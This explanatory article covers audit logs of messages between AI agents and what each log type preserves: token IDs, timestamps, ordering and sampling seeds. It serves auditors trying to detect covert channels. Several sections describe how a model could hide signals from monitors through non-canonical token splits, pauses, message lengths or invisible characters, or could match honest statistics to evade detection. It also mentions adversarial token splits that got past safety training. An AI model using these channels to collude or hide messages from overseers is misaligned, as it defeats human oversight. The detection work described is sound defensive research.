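# What audit logs of messages between AI models keep and lose: text, token IDs, timestamps, order and sampling data

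## How a message between models is produced, delivered and logged

A multi-agent system is a group of AI models that work on a task by exchanging messages. One model may divide up the job while others search for information, write code or check results, and each sends its results as text. The software that carries these messages usually logs them. An auditor (a developer, a company's safety team or an outside investigator) reads the log to find out what the models sent one another, and in particular whether the messages carried anything that a reader of the text would miss.

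Most such logs store the text of each message, the names of the sender and receiver, and a time. Language models read and write text as sequences of integers, called token IDs, and usually choose each integer partly at random. Each choice happens at a particular time, and the finished messages reach the receiver in a particular order. The token IDs, random choices, timing and order can all change while the text stays the same, so each can carry information. How much an auditor can detect depends on which of these the log recorded.

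### The path of a message

A *token* is a piece of text that has its own number, called a *token ID*, in a model's vocabulary. It can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or occasionally a fragment of a single character. A *tokenizer* encodes text into token IDs and decodes token IDs into text. It produces one standard sequence of IDs for any given text, called the *canonical tokenization*, although other sequences may decode to the same characters.

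Suppose agent A sends agent B a message of 1,000 tokens, roughly 4,000 characters of English. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, a documentation page for people who train models over a web interface, divides a request to a model into six stages: a structured request, a prompt string, prompt token IDs, generated token IDs, a decoded string and a parsed response. Producing A's message takes all six stages, and the message then goes through the first three as part of B's input.

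The request to A starts as a list of earlier messages and instructions in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A *chat template*, a short program that comes with the model, joins the list into one string with markers for who is speaking, and the tokenizer converts the string into token IDs. An ordinary log keeps the list but drops the string and the token IDs. The list alone is not enough to determine which tokens A received. Microsoft's *Serving LLMs under Agent-lightning*, which documents a framework for training agents, warns that different serving programs can give the model substantially different tokens for the same request.

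A's model now computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and repeats this for each token it generates. With a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, a 1,000-token message requires 100 million scores, and an ordinary log keeps none of them. The *sampler* uses each set of scores to choose one token. According to the documentation for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, the sampler first limits the candidates to a list of allowed tokens if there is one, removes forbidden words, and applies biases and penalties. Code on Hugging Face, adapted from an older version of the same sampler, shows the remaining steps. After the penalties, it applies temperature, which increases or reduces the differences between scores, then top-p and top-k truncation, which discards unlikely candidates, and finally draws a token.

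The draw uses numbers that look random but come from a formula, and the *sampler seed* is the formula's starting number. The same scores, settings and seed give the same token, barring small numerical differences. A text log has no field for the seed and often omits the settings too.

The *log-probability* of a token is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it when choosing. It is about −0.7 for a token with a probability of 1 in 2 and about −4.6 for one with a probability of 1 in 100. Some servers can return the log-probability with each token. In vLLM's raw mode, the server computes it before the sampler makes any adjustments, so it may not reflect the probability with which the token was actually sampled.

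The server appends the chosen token ID to the sequence, and the model computes new scores for the next position. For a 1,000-token message, this happens 1,000 times, each at a different moment. An ordinary log records only one timestamp for the whole message, and it is not always clear whether that timestamp marks when generation started, when it ended, or when another program wrote the log entry.

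Decoding then turns the IDs into bytes and the bytes into characters. The log permanently loses the IDs at this step, because different ID sequences can decode to the same string. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), in a discussion of training agents over many turns, explains that a model sometimes generates a valid but non-standard sequence for a string. The server also parses the string into a structured response, with separate fields for reasoning, ordinary chat and tool calls. According to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, parsing may change whitespace and formatting in a tool call, and some parsers correct faulty JSON, so the stored JSON may be valid where A's was not.

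The operator of a multi-agent system can log a model's token IDs only if the interface returns them. The chat interfaces that most agent software uses have historically returned only strings. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the token IDs of both the prompt and the response on request. According to Microsoft, OpenAI's public interface exposes token counts and log-probabilities but not token IDs.

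The message leaves A and may wait in a queue before it reaches B. A text log doesn't record separate times for sending and receipt, or which other messages B had received by then. Timestamps from several machines are not a reliable way to recover the order, because the machines' clocks differ, so Microsoft's framework assigns increasing sequence numbers from one central store. A person who opens the log sees the *rendered text*, which is the characters that decoding produced, as a screen displays them.

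B's software adds A's text to B's list of messages, applies B's chat template, and encodes the result with B's tokenizer. B therefore reads a canonical tokenization of the text, even if A generated a different token sequence. If A and B are different models with different vocabularies, their token IDs can't be compared. The template may also remove content. LMSYS cites Qwen3 and Kimi K2, two families of reasoning models whose default templates remove the model's own reasoning from before the last user message. NVIDIA adds that coding agents often summarise or truncate their history as it grows. A log entry showing that A's message arrived is therefore weak evidence that the message was still in B's model's context ten steps later, when B made the decision under investigation.

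### Five kinds of record

The fields that drop out along this path fall into natural groups, and a log can restore one group without the others.

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Text log | Rendered text, sender, receiver and one timestamp per message |
| Token log | A text log plus the exact token IDs that the sender generated and the receiver read |
| Timed log | A token log plus the time at which each token was emitted and each message was sent and received |
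| Order record | Sequence numbers and links showing which messages an agent had received before it sent the next |
| Replayable log | A token log plus the seed, the sampling settings and the exact model and software versions |

A timed log and a replayable log both extend the token log, but neither contains the other. With only a timed log, an auditor may know to the microsecond when each token appeared but be unable to check why the sampler picked it. An order record can accompany any of the other logs. *Replay* means running the input and output from a replayable log through a trusted copy of the model to check each token choice. A *benign mismatch* is a token that differs between the original run and an honest replay because of small numerical differences.

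Some designs for agent logs hold less than a text log. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for AI agents that records every call an agent makes as an unalterable event. The fields it names are the caller, an identifier for the capability used, digests of the input and the output, the policy version and the result of the permission check. A digest is a short fingerprint of some data. An auditor can use it to confirm that a text stored elsewhere is the original, but nobody can rebuild the text from it. The paper also lists variation in timing, output size and call frequency as forms of attack, and proposes padding and pacing what agents send out to counter them. That may well reduce the leak, but it leaves an auditor little evidence for checking afterwards whether anyone attempted such an attack.

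### What an auditor can recompute

An auditor can reconstruct some of the fields that a log omits. With the token IDs of the prompt and the message, the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the sampling settings, the auditor can run the whole sequence through the model again to get the scores at each of the 1,000 positions, then calculate the log-probabilities from those scores. Decoding the token IDs gives the rendered text. Omitting these fields saves storage space, but recovering them later takes computing time.

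Recomputed log-probabilities can differ from the original ones. Yao, Liu and colleagues compared two programs running the same weights and found that they could assign significantly different probabilities to the same token, in some cases 1 in one program and 0 in the other. Recomputation also requires the exact preceding tokens, because each probability depends on everything before it. LMSYS notes that a token's probability can change dramatically when the preceding sequence differs only slightly. So an auditor who has only the text and encodes it again (*retokenization*) gets correct log-probabilities for a sequence that A may never have generated. If a provider deletes an old model's weights, every field in its customers' logs that could have been recomputed is lost.

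An auditor cannot recover the original token IDs from text alone, because several token sequences can produce the same string. Emission times and delivery order are specific to one run on particular machines, so a later run won't reproduce them. If the seed was short and the auditor has the token IDs and near-exact probabilities, a search through candidate seeds might find one that reproduces the message. But if the server drew numbers for all its requests from one running generator, the message had no seed of its own to find, so an auditor should treat an unrecorded seed as lost.

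For the designer of a log, when each field must be recorded matters more than how many fields there are. Log-probabilities can be added later, but token IDs, times, order and seed must be recorded while the message is being produced.

### Covert channels and the limits of any test

People worried that programs might pass information through something other than their messages long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to its owner. Even if the program is forbidden to write files or send messages, it could encode the data in its bill, or open and close files in a pattern that another program can detect. It could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that a second program could read the data from changes in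 the system's performance. This channel would be slow and prone to errors, but with a good encoding it could still transmit the data reliably.

Lampson sorted these leaks into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels such as system load, which he defined as those "not intended for information transfer at all". Millen reports in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that the field later counted storage channels as covert too, and used the name "information hiding" for unauthorized information sent inside permitted communication. Two agents that are allowed to talk to each other are closer to information hiding. The broader sense of "covert channel" is the useful one for logs. In this sense, a *covert channel* is a way to pass information through a feature of a system that was not meant to carry it, such as the split of a word into tokens, a pause, or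 the order of two messages.

Lampson also saw why such leaks are hard to investigate. A program that does its job badly leaves incorrect outputs, but one that leaks generally leaves no evidence unless somebody was recording the feature it varied. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written twenty years later for the US National Computer Security Center, Gligor (1993) found that the audit formats then in use identified processes, objects, security levels, events and outcomes, but had no field for the variables through which covert channels worked.

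There is a simple limit on what any examination of a log can achieve. Let $x$ stand for the complete contents of a log, $P_0(x)$ for the probability of those contents when the agents behave honestly, and $P_1(x)$ for their probability when the agents use a covert channel. A test is any rule that raises an alarm with some probability $t(x)$ between 0 and 1 after looking at $x$. Its false-alarm rate $F$ and its detection rate $D$ are

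$$F=\sum_x t(x)P_0(x), \qquad D=\sum_x t(x)P_1(x).$$

If covert and honest behaviour produce the same distribution of log entries, then $P_0(x)=P_1(x)$ for every $x$, so the two sums are equal term by term and $D=F$. The test therefore flags covert and honest behaviour at the same rate. Since $t$ was arbitrary, this holds for every test, including a very capable model that reads the log.

When the distributions differ, the same sums show by how much a test can do better than guessing:

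$$D-F=\sum_x t(x)\,[P_1(x)-P_0(x)]\;\le\sum_{x:\,P_1(x)>P_0(x)}[P_1(x)-P_0(x)].$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. A test reaches it by flagging exactly those logs that are more likely under covert behaviour than without it. Deleting a field cannot increase the distance, because an auditor with the longer log could run any test that uses only the shorter one.

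This view of hidden messages comes from *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000), which treats the observer's task as a choice between two statistical hypotheses. It measures security by relative entropy, a standard way to quantify how far one distribution is from another. If the relative entropy is 0.02 (in natural units), a textbook inequality implies that the observer's detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 10 percentage points. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) recovers Cachin's definition as a special case of a framework for monitoring language models.

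More precise timestamps can reveal a leak that coarser ones hide. Suppose B asks A a yes-or-no question at the start of every minute, and A answers after a pause of either one second (short) or two seconds (long). When A is honest, one pause in ten is long, whatever the answer. When A is leaking a secret, it gives the same answers but uses the pauses to encode the secret's bits, so half of them are long. If a text log records only the minute, the two cases look identical, and no test can distinguish them. If the log records times to a tenth of a second, the auditor can see the pauses and raise an alarm whenever at least three of ten are long. An honest A whose pauses are independent sets off this alarm about 7% of the time, and a leaking A about 95% of the time.

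The sender can respond by choosing a code in which only one pause in ten is long, with no other pattern. The timed log then also looks the same in both cases, so no test on those pauses can detect the signal. The channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per answer to at most 0.47.

The rule applies only to the evidence included in $x$. An auditor who also holds a copy of the secret can compare it with the pauses, and the joint distribution of pauses and secret differs between an honest and a leaking A. A recorded seed helps in a similar way. Even if A's token choices match the honest frequencies perfectly, the seed determines the single token that an honest A would produce at each position (benign mismatches aside), so a token that A picked for another reason can stand out. In practice, the auditor also has to know $P_0$, and must usually estimate it from traffic presumed honest, produced by models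 that their makers keep changing. An alarm may therefore reflect a new model version or a busy server.

### Who could have seen it

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) sets out minimum conditions for a covert channel between two programs, which require more than variation alone. For a storage channel, both programs must have access to the same attribute of a shared resource, the sender must be able to change it, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and the two need some way to start and to stay synchronized. A timing channel also requires that both have access to a time reference, such as a clock.

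If B's software receives text and encodes it again, B's model gets the same token IDs however A's model split the words into tokens. A language model also has no clock, so pauses in A's sending do not affect B's model unless B's software adds arrival times to the prompt or the model can call a tool that returns the time.

But B may not be the receiver. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) assumes a confederate who watches an agent's outgoing traffic. Such a person can time messages without reading them. Another agent on the same hardware might notice a change in load, as in Lampson's example. A program that requests token IDs from A's server receives the split that B does not. Microsoft's framework collects token IDs to train models on them, so a later model could conceivably read them too.

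An auditor can therefore compare what the log holds with what B, or anyone else able to watch, could have observed. Even a log that holds everything the observer saw does not guarantee detection, because sender and receiver may share a key. Gligor pointed out that an audit trail cannot in general reveal the leaked information, since the sender can encrypt it first, and that encrypted data and noise look alike in the record. Detection is harder still when the log holds less than the observer saw. If A and B exchange token IDs directly and the log stores only text, A can signal to B by varying how it splits words into tokens, without changing the logged text.

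## What is lost when token IDs are stored as text

An auditor who re-encodes the stored text of A's message gets the canonical tokenization, which is usually the sequence A's model generated. Exceptions are rare enough in honest traffic to serve as evidence, but the auditor can find them only if the original IDs were recorded.

Text logs lose the split into tokens. They also lose other details, because agent software rewrites tool calls, drops reasoning from the prompt and deletes invisible characters. B's model receives some of these details but not others, so the losses matter to an auditor in different ways.

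### One string, several token sequences

Most current models use *byte-pair encoding* (BPE) to turn text into tokens. As Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, the algorithm starts with single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text, makes a new token out of that pair, and repeats. Each round adds one merge rule to a list. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into single characters and applies the rules in the order it learned them, until no rule applies.

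Suppose a toy tokenizer has learned four rules, in this order: H+e makes He, l+o makes lo, He+l makes Hel, and Hel+lo makes Hello. It encodes "Hello" in four steps:

H e l l o → He l l o → He l lo → Hel lo → Hello

The encoder always returns a single token for "Hello", but the intermediate pieces are still in the vocabulary, and a model can generate any token in its vocabulary at any step. In LMSYS's example, it may produce Hel and then lo. The decoder joins the pieces, so the log shows "Hello" in both cases. With this small vocabulary, seven sequences decode to "Hello". The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text.

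vLLM gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as H+AVING, while the tokenizer encodes the same word as HAV+ING. This can happen if the rule that makes HAV comes earlier in the list than the rule that makes AVING. By the time the encoder reaches the later rule, the letters AV already belong to HAV. AVING can still be in the vocabulary because it is useful in "SAVING". Both versions of "HAVING" have two tokens, so even a log that recorded token counts would show no difference.

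Write $\text{enc}$ for the encoder, $\text{dec}$ for the decoder and $s$ for a sequence of token IDs. The sequence is canonical if

$$\text{enc}(\text{dec}(s))=s$$

and non-canonical otherwise. An auditor who has the IDs can run this test by decoding the message and encoding it again. For BPE it is enough to check each pair of neighbouring tokens in the same way, so the auditor can also find the exact place where the model departed from the standard split.

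Chatzi and colleagues prove that a non-canonical token sequence stays non-canonical whatever tokens are added after it. They call a tokenizer with this property *non-recovering*. For BPE, the proof establishes the contrapositive. Suppose that a sequence $s$ followed by a token $t$ is canonical. Then no merge crossed the boundary between $s$ and $t$ when the encoder processed the whole text. The merges to the left of that boundary are therefore the same ones, in the same order, that the encoder would make if the text ended there. Encoding the text of $s$ alone therefore gives $s$, so $s$ is canonical.

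The theorem also covers WordPiece and Unigram, two other common tokenization methods. Unigram picks the split with the highest product of token scores, so if another split of the first part scores higher than $s$, it still does after both scores are multiplied by the score of $t$.

Real tokenizers usually split text into word-like chunks before merging anything, and the theorem then holds only under some mild extra conditions. In *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, Yan and Murawaki (2025) ran the test after every generated token and found many mismatches that later disappeared. These temporary mismatches made up 82% of all mismatches in a Japanese model, 88% in a Chinese one and 9% in an English one. The Japanese and Chinese models often generate tokens that contain only part of a character, which isn't valid text until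 the next token completes it. The theorem, however, assumes that every sequence decodes to a valid string. This probably explains many of the temporary mismatches and is a good reason to test the finished message rather than each step.

### How often honest models do this

The lowest mismatch rates come from models continuing ordinary web text. Jiang (2026), in *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography*, measured three base models (trained only to continue text) with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using texts that followed the probabilities of ordinary sampling at temperature 1. The rate was 2.7 mismatched tokens per 1,000 for English, 4.1 for Chinese and 8.0 for Japanese, and no setting exceeded 11. A token counts as mismatched if the stretch of text it covers is not also a single token in the other version. Mismatched tokens in both versions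 are counted, so Hel+lo against Hello gives three.

Yan and Murawaki generated 1,000 texts at each of several lengths from three models with 7 billion parameters. Between 0.16% and 0.56% of tokens were mismatched, again counting both versions. The share of texts with at least one mismatch rose with length, from 4–9% at 25 tokens to 34–66% at 400 tokens.

Chatzi and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models, which are closer to those used in agent systems. In German, 5 to 29% of whole outputs were non-canonical, depending on the model and the task. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 5% on rephrasing tasks and 29% on maths problems. The same model twice translated an English sentence into identical German text, but used 26 tokens one time and 28 the other because it split the words for "southeastern" and "Brazil" differently. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic also sometimes returned the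 same string with different token counts. The Gemini model never did so in these experiments, though under 1% of its outputs were non-canonical.

None of these figures can serve as a general baseline, because most come from small open models and the rate depends on the language, the task and the sampling settings. An auditor investigating a recent model that writes English and code would have to measure the rate in that model on similar work.

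### Testing a 1,000-token message

Suppose the auditor has done so and found an average of three mismatched tokens per 1,000-token message, close to Jiang's rate for English. The message under investigation contains nine. If mismatched tokens occurred independently of one another, their number $N$ would roughly follow a Poisson distribution with mean 3, and the probability of nine or more in an honest message would be

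$$P(N\ge 9)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{8}\frac{e^{-3}\,3^k}{k!}\approx 0.004.$$

That looks like strong evidence, since only one honest message in 250 would reach this number. But mismatched tokens can't be independent, because a single unusual split of "Hello" produces three at once. If they always come in threes, the nine tokens amount to three unusual splits where honest messages average one. The probability of three or more is then

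$$1-e^{-1}\left(1+1+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\approx 0.08,$$

so the same alarm would go off for one honest message in 12.

This clustering appears in Yan and Murawaki's data. At 400 tokens, their rates imply an average of 1.5 to 3.7 mismatched tokens per text, depending on the model. If mismatches were independent, 77 to 98% of the texts would have contained at least one. Only 34 to 66% did, which fits clusters of about two to four tokens.

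Repeated words make the clustering worse. Chatzi and colleagues found that in longer German translations by one of OpenAI's models, once the model had split a word in a non-canonical way, every later occurrence had the same split in 88% of cases and the canonical split in 10%. An honest report that mentions one oddly split surname ten times could therefore contain 30 mismatched tokens.

A better test counts each unusually split word once, however often it appears. If honest messages average one such word each, an alarm at five or more has a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. If a sender adds three on average, this alarm catches only 37% of single messages. Pooled over ten messages, the total is about 10 for honest messages and about 40 for that sender's, so an alarm at 20 or more would catch practically every such sender with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. These figures still assume that different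 words are split independently, which is doubtful when all ten messages discuss the same foreign names. Setting the threshold from the actual spread of counts in a few thousand honest messages is safer than using a formula.

The auditor's own test can also create mismatches. Jiang found that Hugging Face's default decoder removes spaces before some punctuation, so the text no longer encodes to the original tokens even if the model's split was canonical. A tokenizer can also merge the end of the prompt with the beginning of the output, which accounted for 14 of the 88 texts in Jiang's main experiment that did not encode back to their original tokens. The special markers around chat messages should prevent most such merges, but the auditor still needs to encode the message in its original context, with the same tokenizer version.

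Even with a well-calibrated count of unusual splits, an auditor will miss a sender that keeps the number typical of honest traffic and chooses only which words to split. The auditor can then check whether the model tends to split those words in honest traffic. The tokens' log-probabilities would help, since they show how unlikely each split was.

### Who receives the split

In most agent systems, B's software encodes A's text again, so B's model never receives A's original division of the text into tokens. An alarm about A's tokens in such a system, however strange they look, is evidence of a message to B only if B had another way to get A's token IDs.

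Some systems do pass token IDs along, because training agents by reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of the exact tokens that a model generated. If the software stores text and encodes it again, the IDs may change, a problem that vLLM calls *retokenization drift*. The usual remedy is a *token-in-token-out* system, which keeps the IDs and feeds them back unchanged. LMSYS's condition for such a system is that one turn's prompt and response together form the unaltered beginning of the next turn's prompt.

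In such a system, A's model rereads its own splits at every later turn, so the sender and the receiver could be the same model at different times. If the software passes A's token sequence to another agent that uses the same vocabulary, that agent reads the same splits. An agent that continues from A's cached model state also continues from A's splits, because this state consists of intermediate numbers that the server computed from A's actual tokens and kept so that the model doesn't have to process them again.

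Training systems that store token IDs already hold the evidence an auditor needs, but their own checks tend to ignore it. In Miles, the training framework that LMSYS describes, a component called TokenSeqComparator compares the stored tokens with those produced by rendering the whole conversation again from its messages. It first checks that the special markers between messages match, then decodes the segments between the markers and compares them as text, so two different splits of the same word pass. This is sensible for training, where a strict comparison would flag many harmless differences. But an auditor needs to find the differences this check lets through, which would require also comparing the IDs directly.

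Two studies bear on the separate question of whether a model could make use of unusual splits. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three instruction-tuned models the same questions from 20 mostly English benchmarks, with the text split in three ways: into the usual tokens, at random into smaller pieces, and into single characters. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) ran a similar experiment with six tasks in 27 languages. The table gives the share of their normal performance that the models kept with unusual splits.

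| Study | Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen3-8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B did considerably worse in the second study than in the first. The tasks and the way of drawing random splits also differed, so language may not explain the whole gap. But Ghosh and Jyothi did find larger losses in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. They left out nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. This also leaves little room to hide information in how the text is split.

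The split clearly affects the models' answers. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of large numbers from the right instead of the left, Llama-3.1-8B's score on additions and subtractions rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Neither study tested whether a model can detect which of two splits it received and act on it, which a covert channel would require. The results make it plausible that a model could learn to do this, but they don't show that any model does so now.

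Zheng and colleagues also observed that instruction-tuned models generally answered in canonical tokens even when the question was not in canonical form, while base models produced misspelled nonsense. An auditor should therefore be slow to attribute unusual tokens in A's output to unusual tokens in its input, although a model tends to repeat an odd split from earlier in its own output.

These results matter even if nobody is hiding anything. Suppose B received token IDs directly and made a serious mistake. An auditor with only a text log encodes the prompt again, runs the model and gets the right answer, because the model is now reading different tokens. The experiments changed the tokens throughout the question, so the few odd tokens in an honest message should usually have a much smaller effect. Deliberately chosen tokens can have a large effect. Ghosh and Jyothi cite earlier English-only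 work in which adversarial splits of a harmful request got past a model's safety training while the text stayed the same. A text log of such an attack would show the model answering a request it normally refuses, but not the token split that caused it to answer.

### Tool calls and rewritten history

The text of a tool call itself often changes before it reaches the log. The server stores each call as a structured object, and the chat template later turns it back into a string using its own formatting conventions. In an example from LMSYS, the model wrote a call without spaces, and it came back with a space after every comma and colon. In NVIDIA's example, the template puts the function's name on its own line.

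A log of the structured object therefore omits the model's spacing and any signal in it. If B's software works from the same object, B's model doesn't receive the original spacing either, but an agent or person who reads the raw output does.

Prime Intellect wrote *renderers* (2026), a software library for converting between messages and tokens, in response to this kind of problem. The company found that a model's "false" could come back as "False" because the server had converted it to a Python value and back. Parsing could also drop empty parameters or reorder fields. Some agent software also repairs faulty tool calls. One such function, in the coding agent opencode, can change the tool name "Bash" to "bash" or insert an invalid call that the model never wrote. An auditor who reads the repaired version might blame A for something the software did, or miss an error that A made.

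A text log also does not distinguish a special token from ordinary text that looks the same. A model opens a tool call with one special token, which prints as a short tag. If a user types that tag or a web page contains it, the tokenizer encodes it as several ordinary tokens, which do not open a tool call. Prime Intellect therefore searches for the token ID, because a search of the decoded text can mistake a quoted tag for a tool call.

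Some chat templates remove reasoning from before the last user message, so the reasoning a model can read changes during a task. LMSYS points out that some agent software also labels terminal output, or a request to try again, as a user message. Each such message makes the template remove reasoning that the model could still read one step before. The complete log may show A working out a plan at step 3 and acting at step 8, and an auditor could miss that the plan was no longer in A's prompt by then. An auditor who has only the final prompt sees no plan and may conclude that A never wrote one.

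Even token-in-token-out systems such as Miles add tokens that no model generated. Qwen3 stops at its end-of-message marker, but its template requires a line break after the marker, so Miles adds one. For the GLM-4.7 model, Miles sometimes replaces the last marker because the next message comes from a different speaker than the model predicted. A token log has to mark these changes, or an auditor will attribute them to the model.

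### Characters that a screen does not show

A text log can also contain more than its reader sees. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes characters with no visible width, marks that reverse the direction of the text, and letters from different alphabets that look the same. Metere gives the example of replacing the Latin letter o in "Please confirm your password" with the Cyrillic о, which looks the same on a screen.

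Unlike an unusual token split, these characters, including the Cyrillic letter, have their own bytes, so they survive when A's software sends the text and B's software encodes it again. B's model gets different token IDs and can in principle react to them. An auditor can find the characters without a token log if the text log kept them exactly, because a simple program can list invisible characters and words that mix alphabets. Some of these are legitimate, since Persian spelling uses a zero-width character and many emoji contain one, so how often they appear in honest messages again depends on the language.

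Evidence of hidden characters is lost if a filter cleans the text before the log stores it. The monitor for outgoing agent messages that Metere proposed in May 2026 has ten stages for text. The first, the *canonicalizer*, removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters, and standardises whitespace and the order of JSON fields, so that every later stage receives clean text. If the operator logs the message after this stage, a message with hidden characters produces the same entry as an otherwise identical message without them, and no test on the log can tell them apart.

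Metere tested the monitor against programs that hid random bits in messages, with 20 trials for each method. The tests included the default mode, which changes only what the design treats as safe to change.

| What carried the hidden bits | Capacity removed by default | Trials flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 100% | 100% |
| Direction marks | 100% | 100% |
| Look-alike letters | 100% | 100% |
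| Number of spaces | 0% | 100% |
| Repeated punctuation | 0% | 100% |
| Choice of synonyms | 0% | 100% |

With every stage switched on, the monitor removed all the measured capacity in each row. Metere works for Enclawed, a vendor, and built both the monitor and the programs that attacked it, so the perfect scores show that the monitor stops the methods its designer anticipated. The flagged trials all contained hidden bits, so they give a detection rate but no false-alarm rate. The paper is also unclear about how the monitor treats spaces. An illustration shows the canonicalizer removing extra spaces, but in the benchmark, bits hidden in spaces got through the default mode even though the canonicalizer was active.

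Such a filter may well be worth having, because it stops the leak from reaching B. But an investigator may care most about whether A tried to leak something, and checking that requires the unfiltered message. A digest of the original would prove that the filter changed the message but wouldn't show what it changed. Storing both versions preserves evidence of the attempt and a record of what B received, with access to the original restricted if it may contain secrets.

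### Which token IDs to log

The log should store the token IDs sampled from the sender's model, in order, including reasoning, special markers and the token that ended the message. The server has to save these IDs before it decodes or parses anything. The log should also store the IDs of the full prompt given to receiver B's model, after the chat template and all filters have been applied. An operator who runs vLLM can get both lists by setting one option in each request.

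An auditor needs both the IDs that A's model produced and the IDs that B's model received. If A's record shows H+AVING and B's shows HAV+ING, the auditor knows that A's model made an unusual split and that B's model didn't receive it. If both show H+AVING, the IDs reached B either directly or through a component that the system's diagram may omit. B's record alone would look normal in the first case, and in either case A's record alone wouldn't show whether the split could have influenced B. If the system passes cached model state, the log also needs the IDs from which the server computed that state, since B's visible prompt may begin only after them.

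The IDs are useful only together with the exact tokenizer and chat template, so the log should identify the version of each. It should also record where each token came from. Prime Intellect's library already labels every token with the number of its message and uses a separate value for tokens that the template added. A similar label could mark a line break or end marker that the software inserted into A's output. When agent software repairs a tool call or shortens the history, Prime Intellect recommends recording the change as an explicit event. An auditor can then see both what the model wrote and how the software changed it.

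An operator who runs the server but doesn't want to store IDs can prevent unusual splits. Chatzi and colleagues propose *canonical generation*, in which the sampler rejects any token that would make the sequence non-canonical. In their German translation test with Llama-3.1-8B, the quality score was 0.70 with this method and 0.72 without it, a difference within the margin of error, and the time per token rose from 0.019 to 0.020 seconds. The exact decoded output and the tokenizer version are then enough to recover A's IDs, as long as the log stores that output before any parser or filter changes it.

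Customers of commercial models often can't log token IDs themselves. Like OpenAI's interface, the Gemini and Claude interfaces returned no token IDs when Chatzi and colleagues tested them, so the provider would have to log the IDs for the customer.

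## Message length: visible characters and hidden token counts

Customers who can't get token IDs usually still get token counts, because most providers charge by the token. A count contains much less information than the tokens, but an auditor can compare it with the stored text. That comparison only makes sense if the auditor knows which length each number measures.

### Four lengths of one message

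"Please confirm your password" displays as 28 characters and takes up 28 bytes in UTF-8, the usual way of storing text. Replacing one Latin o with a Cyrillic о adds a byte but leaves the number of characters the same. The number of tokens depends on how the sender's model split the text.

The number of tokens billed can be far higher than the number in the visible answer, because reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it without showing it in full. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) prints the record of one call to OpenAI's o4-mini, which lists 2,950 output tokens, 2,624 of them reasoning. The customer paid for about nine times as many tokens as the 326 they received. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens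 by ten to one or more, so this call was not unusual.

| Length | Record that preserves it |
|---|---|
| Characters displayed | Text log, if it stores the exact text |
| Bytes sent | Text log for the message itself; a network record for the packets that carried it |
| Tokens generated | Token log |
| Tokens billed | The provider's usage record or bill |

### Testing visible length

A sender can pass information by making its messages longer or shorter. If the receiver can reliably distinguish four ranges of length, each message can carry up to two bits. A text log preserves the lengths the receiver saw, so an auditor can investigate this without any other record of the exchange. The auditor does need a baseline of honest messages from the same model version, with the same instructions, language, output limit and kind of task.

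Suppose agent A summarises web pages for agent B. The auditor sorts 1,000 honest summaries by length and divides them into four ranges of 250. The auditor then takes one summary from each of 40 separate tasks under investigation. About 10 should fall in each range, but the counts are 17, 4, 3 and 16. The chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of how far observed counts $O_i$ are from expected counts $E_i$, is

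$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}=\frac{7^2+6^2+7^2+6^2}{10}=17.$$

An alarm threshold of 11.3 flags about 1% of honest samples, and only about 0.07% reach 17. A sender that wants the receiver to tell short messages from long ones might well avoid medium lengths. But the same gap in lengths would appear if half the pages were brief news items and the other half scientific papers, so the auditor should check the tasks before accusing anyone.

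A more careful sender can match the distribution of lengths in honest traffic and put its signal in their order. In honest traffic, a long message often follows another long one because both deal with the same subtask. The auditor can mark each message as above or below the baseline median and count how often the mark changes from one message to the next. Suppose it changes 30% of the time in honest traffic, independently of earlier changes. When the lengths follow encrypted bits, it changes about 50% of the time, because encrypted bits look like coin flips.

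Forty consecutive messages contain 39 neighbouring pairs, so the auditor expects about 12 switches from an honest sender and 19 or 20 from the covert one. If the auditor raises an alarm at 19 or more switches, the false-alarm rate is 1.1% and the covert sender is caught 63% of the time. With 100 messages, a threshold of 41 gives the same false-alarm rate and catches the covert sender about 96% of the time. The auditor can detect the covert sender because its message lengths are less predictable than an honest sender's.

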